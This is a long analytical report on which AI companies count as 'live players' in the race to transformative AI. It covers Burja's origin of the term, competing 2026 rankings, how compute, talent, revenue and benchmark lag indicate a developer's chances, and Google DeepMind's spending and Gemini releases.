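# Live players in the race to build transformative AI: what the term means and which developers qualify

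## What "live player" means and who has drawn up lists

In writing about artificial intelligence, a live player is a developer with a real chance of being the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most scientific research and skilled work. Developing one leading model now costs billions of dollars, so there are few candidates. Investors, governments and safety researchers want to know who they are, and the published answers conflict. Some of the conflict is about the companies themselves, but much of it arises because "live player" had another meaning before anyone applied it to AI.

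### Burja's live and dead players

Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decay, first distinguished live players from dead ones in the essay *Live versus Dead Players*. A live player is a person or well-coordinated group that can do things it has not done before, while a dead player works from a script. Burja considers Apple to have been live under Steve Jobs but not under Tim Cook, and counts Russia as live because it has acted in ways that were new for modern Russia.

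According to Burja, a group can be live only if its members coordinate tightly and have a living tradition of knowledge, with at least one theorist among them. A tradition is living while its founders still practise it, or once they have passed it on to people who understand it. A firm can therefore keep its buildings, patents and procedures and still stop being live if the people who knew why the procedures worked have left.

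Some readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, were not persuaded. The most detailed critic thought "live" and "dead" were too extreme, since originality is a matter of degree and someone who follows a script can still have a large effect on the world. The critic also distrusted the language of games. Burja had sorted the benefits of being live into offensive and defensive ones, but the critic argued that most of what people do outside artificial contests is neither. The critic added that Burja had offered no evidence that new things require tight coordination, and that a loose group may produce just as much originality through its individual members.

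Another commenter defended the two-way split, arguing that impact tends to be heavy-tailed, with a few cases far outweighing all the others, so a crude yes-or-no label captures most of what matters. In charity, for example, the commenter said that sorting programmes into "plausibly effective" and "ineffective" provides about 90% of the benefit, because the best are many times better than the average. The critic reasonably replied that if the distribution is that lopsided, the line should separate the most original actors from everyone else, and that Burja's line is far lower, since Russia qualified only by doing what plenty of other countries do.

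Burja evidently wrote a further reply himself, saying that the model is meant for prediction and decision-making in adversarial settings and denying that being live is a happy or desirable condition. This defence applies fairly well to AI, where the label isn't a compliment either. Few organisations can afford to build a leading model, which makes the field about as lopsided as the defender of the split supposed, and the companies compete for the same chips, staff and customers.

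### How the term is used of AI

Torenberg and Labenz, in *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast for people who build and study AI, put "Live Player Analysis" into the full name of the show. Nathan Labenz gave a long example of such an analysis in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AMA Part 1*, and named four live players:

- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, which Labenz put first for its profits, its own chips and the breadth of its research;
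- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which no longer had an obvious lead but was level with its rivals almost everywhere;
- Anthropic, which at that moment had the best single model, in Labenz's view, and was unusually good at keeping its staff;
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, which Labenz called debatable and included for the speed of its data-centre construction and Musk's ability to raise money.

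Labenz added that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz would leave xAI out. Labenz himself listed xAI, even though he thought it was so careless about safety that people should not go to work there.

Two rich companies, Meta and Microsoft, missed the list for different reasons. Meta was clearly trying to compete but had fallen behind. Microsoft had chosen to hold back because its agreement with OpenAI already gave it the models it needed, though Labenz warned against underestimating Microsoft.

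Labenz never defines the term, but he seems to use it for a contestant still in the running. He suggests that OpenAI could take enormous financial risks and "continue to be a live player" because a government would rescue it, and that a merger of Anthropic with Google would "take one live player off the board". Neither remark fits Burja's sense of someone capable of novelty, since a bailout does not make a company inventive and a merger need not make anyone less so. The two senses also differ for Microsoft, whose considered decision to let a partner pay for frontier development and to return to it later looks like the conduct of a live player in Burja's sense but does not put the company in contention.

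From here on, "live player" has the second sense and means a developer with a real chance of building transformative AI first. The LessWrong critic's complaint applies to "real", because chances come in degrees. Burja's purpose suggests a threshold, which is that a developer qualifies if someone planning for the arrival of transformative AI would be unwise to ignore that developer. The definition also depends on what "transformative" means. Labenz remarks in the same episode that "transformative" AI is something we "basically already have", which can only be true on a looser reading than the industrial-revolution one.

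Burja's older sense remains useful as evidence because nobody has built transformative AI, so there is no script to follow. A company that can only repeat its rivals' last step will not overtake them unless they stop.

"Frontier developer" is a different label, for a company whose best models are at or near the best in the world. It describes products that exist, while "live player" is a forecast. The two usually go together, though they can come apart. A company might stay near the frontier by training its models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice known as distillation, and have little prospect of ever leading. Another might have the money, chips and researchers to come first and nothing impressive on sale yet. (Laws that regulate frontier developers have definitions of their own.)

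### Five lists from 2026

Commentators often rank AI companies by their progress toward different goals. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several possible goals: artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), AI that improves itself, the best staff, the best models, or just the best test scores. Profit is another, and it is the main criterion in several of the lists.

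In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, second quarter of 2026), Steve Newman counts five companies able to spend the billions that a leading model requires, and judges that three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) had little to show for it. By July, an investor writing on LessWrong counted five "very credible" American companies and ten large laboratories worldwide (*The Warring States Period*). The other two lists, both recent, name only two companies each. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in the *Fortune* commentary *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google.

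| Date | Source | Companies named | What being ahead means there |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution (Labenz) | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic; xAI debatable | Undefined; in practice, strong models and the means to stay in the race |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Second Thoughts (Newman) | Able to spend enough: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI. Setting the pace: OpenAI, Anthropic | The best general-purpose models and coding agents |
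| July 2026 | *The Warring States Period* | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | Competitive models, and profits that last |
| 26 November 2026 | Parekh | Anthropic, OpenAI | Model scores, revenue, computing commitments, market value |
| 4 December 2026 | Pejic | Anthropic, Google | Access to capital and a strong market position |

Anthropic is the only company on every list, if we count Newman's pace-setters as his list. The lists differ on the other companies for two separate reasons.

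The field changed after some of these judgments were made. Newman saw "no obvious reason to believe" that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model, and expected everyone behind OpenAI and Anthropic to have a very hard time catching up. Within a few months, Meta and SpaceX had both released models good enough to make them contenders again. *The Warring States Period*, written by an investor, admits to a similar mistake, having underestimated how willingly investors worldwide would finance challengers and how fast the lead could change hands. Google's standing has changed the most. It was Labenz's first choice in January and Newman's "most surprising failure" by spring, and in December Pejic named it as one of only two contenders.

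The other cause is that the authors set different bars. "Credible" is a low bar in the July essay, whose author says that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was not a true frontier model and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive for its price. Parekh and Pejic, writing eight days apart, disagree about OpenAI, though not much about its technology. Parekh calls the contest neck and neck, reporting that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic tie at about 174 on an index of ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Pejic starts from the companies' finances. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, its operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, and Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market while OpenAI cannot.

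Pejic's argument bears on transformative AI only through the premise that cash often turns directly into better models in this industry. A company that cannot pay for its next model will not be first, but the link between cash and better models is weaker than the premise suggests. On Newman's account, Google, Meta and xAI all had the money and still fell behind, while OpenAI, despite its losses, had a model level with Anthropic's in November 2026. A list drawn up for shareholders can show who is likely to run out of money, but it is a poor guide to who will build transformative AI first, so Pejic's omission of OpenAI is no reason to leave it off a list of live players.

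### Why coming first might matter

In most industries, the first company to build something gets a head start, and then others copy it. The argument that AI will be different rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. As Second Thoughts tells the usual story, whoever has the best AI uses it to speed up their research, which yields a better AI, which speeds up the research again, and competitors fall further behind.

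Newman says this does not explain the lead OpenAI and Anthropic had already built, because until recently AI tools were too weak to make much difference to research. The two companies' early success had attracted investment, customers and talented staff, which brought more success. In 2026 the tools became good enough to matter, and the leaders had them first. When Newman was writing, Anthropic's engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, for general work, but outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity.

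Self-improvement can widen a lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a follower trails the leader by six months, and the leader's newest model then doubles the speed of the leader's research. If the follower never builds an equally good model, the gap widens every month. If it builds one six months later, its research doubles in speed too. It is still six months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so it is twice as far behind in ability. However steep the acceleration, if both companies pass through the same stages at the same speeds, the lag in months stays the same while the difference in ability grows.

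So a lead of a few months could be decisive in two ways. The leader might use that time to do something a follower cannot undo. Labenz objects strongly to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which on Labenz's reading recommends using such a lead to make China give up competing with the democracies. The lead might also grow, either because the leader keeps its best models to itself or because money and researchers flock to it once the self-improvement loop is plainly working. *The Warring States Period* predicts that the lead will grow if any company achieves a real breakthrough in self-improvement.

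Without a breakthrough, the same essay predicts that the lead will keep changing hands, with several companies' models good enough for most purposes. That fits what happened in August 2026, when SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's best model on a widely followed index and just behind Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). This result would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. Copying also helps followers. Newman puts Chinese developers roughly eight months behind and thinks they depend heavily on American models for training data and as a guide to what works. But a company that matches a released model has only caught up with its rival's earlier work. By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models, which were close to each other, according to Zvi's *AI #195* (2026).

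There are signs that progress has sped up. Parekh reports figures that OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict the next word before any training in particular skills. The error fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined, and an unreleased model was already better than any model on sale. Larger training runs could produce the same curve, so the figures don't prove that AI was responsible. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not. If the acceleration is real, a developer six months behind in December 2026 has more ground to make up than one that was six months behind a year earlier.

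## How to judge a developer's chances from outside

Outsiders forecasting which developer will build transformative AI first have to rely on what the companies publish or cannot hide, mainly their chips, staff, money and released models. Each of these can mislead, usually because the things outsiders can count only roughly indicate a developer's chances.

### Compute

The usual measure of a single model's scale is the number of arithmetic operations in its training. A rule of thumb gives it from two facts about the model:

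training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per word-piece × word-pieces of training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each word-piece, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each word-piece and learned from 14.8 trillion word-pieces. Its training therefore took about

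6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule works here because DeepSeek published both numbers, which American developers rarely do. Epoch AI marks its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) as speculative, and gives none at all for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Correct figures would still be a weak guide to who is ahead. On those estimates Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and did better on Epoch's index of ability. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Grok 4's score with little more than 1% of its training compute. (Lawmakers use training FLOP to decide which models to regulate, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".)

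The formula also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Epoch estimates that these, and not the final training runs, took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. So the stock of chips a company can use is more informative than the size of its last model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest estimates for five American developers:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
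|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's |

The unit is Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Developers seldom disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the totals from electricity use, spending and press reports, running many simulations with different values for whatever Epoch doesn't know. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch has to guess how each parent company divides its chips between the AI laboratory, other products and outside customers. Epoch concludes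 that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI, which is a little stronger than the table supports. If the errors in the two companies' estimates are independent, there is roughly one chance in twelve that Anthropic had more computing power.

A developer's total chip count includes both the chips used for research and those used to serve customers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to run its products, so perhaps 0.9 million H100 equivalents went toward its next model. Customers bring in money for more chips, but serving them also takes up chips, so a company with fewer chips and few customers could put a larger share of its compute into research.

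The table is also nearly a year old, and computing capacity grows quickly. OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, went from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet the previous December. The same source estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic has very likely closed part of the gap since December 2025, though spending is only a proxy for capacity because companies pay different prices for the same computing power.

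The biggest owners of AI compute are quite different from its biggest users. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned much. Owning chips gives a developer secure access to compute, but some of those chips may be committed to other uses, and Google rents some of its own to Anthropic. Renting lets a young company grow faster than it could by building, but the owner may be a rival that could want the chips back. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Second Thoughts took the rental of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre as a sign that xAI could not make use of what it had built.

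Promised compute has some value, but it should be discounted the most because it depends on loans, construction and electricity that may not arrive. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing connected with the project. Investors arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off, so they were willing to lend against a forecast. They might be less willing after a bad year, when a struggling developer would most need the money.

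### Talent

Headcount is the easiest measure of talent to find and the least useful. Press reports and market-research firms have given figures for OpenAI's staff that differ by a factor of about two, and even a correct total would count salespeople along with researchers. The proportion of each also changes. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in openings for sales and marketing jobs. A company can grow rapidly by filling such jobs without adding anyone who could improve its next model.

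Job postings are better evidence of intentions, since companies that guard their strategies still have to advertise jobs. For example, a posting for camera engineers suggests that the company is planning a device with a camera. Epoch keeps a daily archive of postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a posting shows what a company lacks or wants, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it found the right person.

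Moves between companies get the most attention, while teams that stay together for years rarely make the news. The recruitment site Zero G Talent reports that two of Google's best-known researchers left within two days of each other: John Jumper for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, for OpenAI. The site infers that Google's size "no longer guarantees retention". Two departures can't support that without knowing roughly how many comparable researchers stayed, and a recruitment site has an interest in making job moves look common.

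It would be more useful to know what share of a company's senior researchers are still there after a year or two, and where the others went. On Burja's account of living traditions, this matters more than the total number of researchers, because a company can keep its code but lose the people who could fix it. A few star researchers may matter less than the group that has already taken several models from first experiment to release.

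Outsiders can also look at which tools a company's own engineers prefer. In spring 2026, according to Second Thoughts, several Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude for Google's equivalent. This report covers only a few people, but they were well placed to compare the two tools and had reason to want Google's to be better.

### Money

Commentators usually quote revenue as a run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Revenue shows that customers find the current models useful and that the company can pay for some of the next ones. It is weaker evidence about research, because a company can earn a great deal from a model that is merely good, cheap and already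 built into office software.

Profit is harder to interpret, since a loss can come from serving customers below cost or from spending heavily on the next model. A company trying to be first should be spending heavily on the next model. Epoch AI has tried to separate research compute from other spending at three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it had to rely on press accounts of the company's own "optimistic" projections and couldn't separate out staff costs.

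The capital a developer has raised is mostly evidence of what investors believe about its chances. Gaining or losing their confidence also affects those chances, because the largest developers are planning data centres that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond what their present profits can cover.

Labenz's ranking in The Cognitive Revolution put Google first partly for its profits and its own chips, which suggests also judging a developer by its financial cushion. A cushion here means the ability to survive a failed model or a bad year without losing its place. Google's is very large because advertising would still pay for research if a new Gemini model failed. An independent company has to rely on its cash, its lenders' patience and perhaps, as Labenz suggests of OpenAI, a government unwilling to let it fail. A rough measure of the cushion is how many years of current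 losses the company could cover without raising more money on good terms.

A financial cushion helps a company stay in the race but doesn't speed up its progress. Second Thoughts observes that established companies often squander opportunities, and describes Google's many existing products as "more of an entanglement than a leg up". A rich parent can also lose interest and close the laboratory. A cushion matters more the longer the race lasts. If transformative AI is ten years away, nearly every developer will have at least one bad year before then, and the cushion could decide which ones survive. If it is eighteen months away, the current quality of a developer's models and research team matters much more.

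### Research output

Published papers are no longer a good guide to an AI company's chances. Second Thoughts notes that the leading American laboratories now quite rarely publish important advances, because they want to protect their advantage, while Chinese developers still publish many of theirs. A ranking by papers would therefore favour companies that are behind. Inventing a method also doesn't ensure that a company will benefit from it. Google developed the key technologies behind modern AI, but OpenAI was the first to turn them into a widely used product.

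Original methods are still worth looking for, but outsiders often have to infer them from a model that does something its rivals can't, or does the same thing at a fraction of the cost. They may wait months for an explanation.

The remaining evidence is scores on tests, called benchmarks. Developers choose which benchmarks to advertise, and that choice can change how a model ranks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K3 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 and nearly four points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent rankings also differ. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a "three-lab race" in which Anthropic led on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm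 Artificial Analysis, while Google led on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to get around the problem by combining many benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise as models improve) and each AI model a single level of ability, using the values that best fit all the known results. Two AI models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The points have no meaning by themselves, but when Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

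Developers can still train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Google DeepMind also funded and took part in Epoch's work on the underlying method, which matters when the index compares Google with its rivals. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

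### Measuring lag

A developer's lag is the time between its model's release and the release of the first model from anyone that scored at least as high. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, and it scored 154.3. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, so Meta's lag was just under seven months. A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap between the model's score and the best score by the rate at which the best score is rising. Muse Spark 1.1 was 8.2 points below Claude Fable 5, the best model then available. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this method also gives a lag of about seven months.

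Epoch's scores are less precise than they look. The 90% range for a leading model usually extends two or three points either way, equivalent to about two months of progress. Published scores also change, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. Meta's first Muse Spark model, for example, had 155.1 points in one Epoch dataset and 152.6 in a later one. Epoch also changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026, so the difference between a July score and a November one may partly reflect the new method.

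Lag on the day of release also flatters companies that release seldom. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 only a little over two months after OpenAI had passed its level. By the end of July Google had released nothing that scored higher, and its lag had grown to more than seven months without anything happening at Google that a release-day measure would record. (By October, on Benaich's account, Google was back among the leaders.)

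Averages for whole groups can also mislead. Epoch reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two measures probably differ because a lag in months counts only levels that the follower has already reached, whereas a gap in points includes the leader's latest jump. After a burst of progress at the top, the figure in months will understate the gap for a while.

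The size of a lag also depends on the kind of ability measured. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

All these figures are based on release dates, but companies use their models before releasing them. Suppose a leader keeps its best model in-house for four months while a follower releases its own immediately. A public lag of five months would then be a real lag of nine. If the follower is the one holding back its model, the public figure overstates the lag. Both cases are plausible, as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's unreleased November model showed. A company could be well on the way to transformative AI before its public scores looked unusual, especially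 if it decided that its model was more valuable for internal research than as a product.

### Level or rate of improvement

A developer that is behind but improving faster will eventually pass the leader if both keep up their pace. For example, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Anthropic did take in more in the third quarter. But two more years of tenfold growth from there would bring its revenue to nearly $7 trillion a year, so this kind of extrapolation is more reliable over short periods.

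Test scores have been less predictable. In April 2025 Meta's best model was almost 12 points below the leader on Epoch's index, and a year later it was six points below. On that trend Meta would have caught up in about another year, but the next model it released, three months later, was more than eight points behind. For xAI, the size of the gap at one time was no better a guide than the trend was for Meta. Grok 4 came within a point of the best model in July 2025, and a year later Grok 4.5 was more than eight points behind. xAI's position changed again within weeks, when it released Grok 4.6.

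Followers can improve quickly because the leader has already shown what works. This advantage shrinks as they approach the front, so rapid catching up is only weak evidence that a developer will overtake the leader. Catching up also takes time, since a developer that scores eight points below the leader and closes the gap by two points a year needs four years to draw level. If transformative AI may arrive within two or three years, current scores deserve more weight than their trend. For a longer race, I would look first at growth in compute, because it supports several attempts at a better model, whereas a jump in scores may reflect one good attempt.

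### From lag to a chance of being first

Being six months behind can mean a good chance of coming first or almost none, depending on how unpredictable the race is. The following illustration is the author's own, with invented numbers. Suppose that a leader and a follower have expected arrival dates at transformative AI that are six months apart. Either could arrive earlier or later than expected, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two arrival dates then has a mean of six months and a standard deviation of σ√2, and the follower's chance of arriving first is

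P = Φ(−6 / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If σ is nine months, the follower arrives first about 32% of the time. If σ is three months, it does so about 8% of the time. Other values give:

| Follower's lag | σ = 3 months | σ = 9 months | σ = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 41% | 45% |
| 6 months | 8% | 32% | 41% |
| 12 months | under 1% | 17% | 32% |

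Recent history gives some idea of which column to use. Between July 2025 and July 2026, xAI's position relative to the leader worsened by about eight points, or seven months of progress. Meta's improved by about five months of progress in the year to April 2026. I picked these examples because the changes were large, but they suggest that three months is too small for σ unless transformative AI is very close. For a horizon of several years, nine months seems reasonable.

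Assuming independence overstates the follower's chance. Most of the uncertainty about transformative AI concerns how hard it is to build, and a surprise about that delays or speeds up every developer. Forecasts of the date can therefore differ by a decade even when the follower has little chance of winning. If σ is nine months and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the follower's chance falls from 32% to about 15%.

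Additional rivals lower every developer's chance of being first. With three followers instead of one, each six months behind with independent errors of nine months, the leader's chance drops from 68% to about 45%. The leader is still the most likely winner, since each follower has about 18%, but it is more likely than not to lose.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a leader's AI tools can widen its lead. If they widen the six-month gap to nine months by the time it matters, the follower's chance falls from 32% to 24%. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but their overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on experiments, data and larger training runs. A leader that works 1.2 times as fast as a rival without such tools gains about 2.4 months a year, which is noticeable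 but not decisive. The effect is probably growing. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Published forecasts mostly predict who will have the best models, which is easier than predicting who will build transformative AI. In the second quarter of 2026 Newman, in Second Thoughts, called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call" and predicted that no other developer would overtake both of them for several years. Newman allowed for exceptions, such as robots that automate physical work, a runaway acceleration of AI research, or a start-up with a new approach, though the leaders might well absorb any new idea. The forecast still held in November, when models from the two companies topped Epoch's index. But it gives no probabilities and doesn't mention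 transformative AI, and a company could lead for years and then lose the lead in the last few months before anyone builds it.

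## Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter, mostly from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outsiders for each step. Google DeepMind can therefore survive mistakes that might put an independent company out of business, and it made several such mistakes in 2026.

### Labenz's case for Google

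In January 2026 Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that he hoped AI would not have a single winner, but that he would pick Google if there had to be one. He argued mainly that Google has room for error, because a company making more than a billion dollars a week in profit can buy data centres, lose a training run, abandon research that leads nowhere and try again. By the third quarter, Alphabet's net income was about two billion dollars a week. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which were in about their seventh generation, and has long been among the best at building and running data centres. Labenz thought no other contender was as strong in either area.

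Google's range of research also protects it if today's methods turn out to be the wrong ones. It works on self-driving cars, robots and biology as well as chatbots. It has also experimented with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage at once and then refine it, whereas ordinary models write one word-piece at a time. Labenz suggested that such a model might write an app in five seconds instead of five minutes. If an idea like this replaces the present approach, Google probably already employs people who understand it. Demis Hassabis, who then ran the laboratory, liked to point out that it had produced most of the past decade's breakthroughs. Labenz discounted this a little, because there used to be few competitors, but still expected Google to produce more breakthroughs than any other organisation.

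This breadth helps most if transformative AI requires a new idea. If larger and better-trained language models are enough, work on cars and robots contributes little, and a smaller company that works only on those models may move faster.

### What the race costs Alphabet

Alphabet is no longer covering its AI spending from its own cash. Its third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion and its operating income $40.6 billion, up 30% on the year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, mostly data centres, servers and chips. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives most of the figures behind this table, in which free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in minus capital spending:

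| Quarter | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $27.9 billion | $24.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | $63–73 billion | about −$21 to −$31 billion |

The last figure assumes that operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its operations brought in about $180 billion over the twelve months to September, so if that amount doesn't grow, it would need some $120 billion from other sources in 2027. Alphabet has already started raising outside money. In June it announced that it had raised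 $84.8 billion by selling shares, and in the third quarter it borrowed another $28.7 billion. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, concluded that Alphabet was funding its expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

Lango is right about the recent quarters, but Alphabet still makes a large operating profit and has chosen to build faster than that profit allows. Some of the building is for paying customers. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion and roughly tripled its operating income to $11.1 billion. Alphabet could return to positive cash flow by building less, though perhaps not quickly, because its latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

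The advertising business looks a little less secure than it did in January. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. Clicks on Google's ads rose 8% that quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Yet Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. AI answers may be satisfying people before they reach an ad, which would explain why clicks grew more slowly even as searches increased, but a single quarter can't establish that. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after the results.

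Google's advertising business should easily last through a race of two or three years. The money it brings in should help Google most in a longer race, but a longer race would also give AI more time to damage that business.

### Gemini in 2026

Google has repeatedly taken the lead and then lost it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both entered Artificial Analysis's index in first place, with Gemini 3.1 Pro leading by four points. Google planned to release a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but it still had not done so in early August. By then, Axios wrote that Google's position suddenly looked "shakier".

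Google DeepMind recovered with its next generation of models, Gemini 4. In July Alphabet said it had begun its most ambitious training run yet, and on 30 September *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first result, a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Google released Argon on 13 October and three more versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) by 18 November.

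Google published a table comparing Argon with its rivals on 19 tests. Argon led outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026). Google chose the tests and measured Argon's score itself on ten of them. The Vals Index, an outside ranking, also put Argon first, by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left out of its table. So Argon did lead on some measures in mid-October, but narrowly, and the table predates the November models with which OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places on Epoch's index.

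The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), and by late October Pichai put the figure at a billion. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, email and documents, so the number reflects distribution as much as the model itself. Pejic reports that Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models and that Google looks like a distant third, but warns that this measure misses much of Google's business AI because Google bundles it with its office software and cloud services.

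### Departures and the problem of size

On 5 August, with Gemini 3.5 Pro months late, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. Hassabis, who had recently proposed a standards body to test the industry's most advanced models, stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as formalising Hassabis's move from management to long-term strategy and science.

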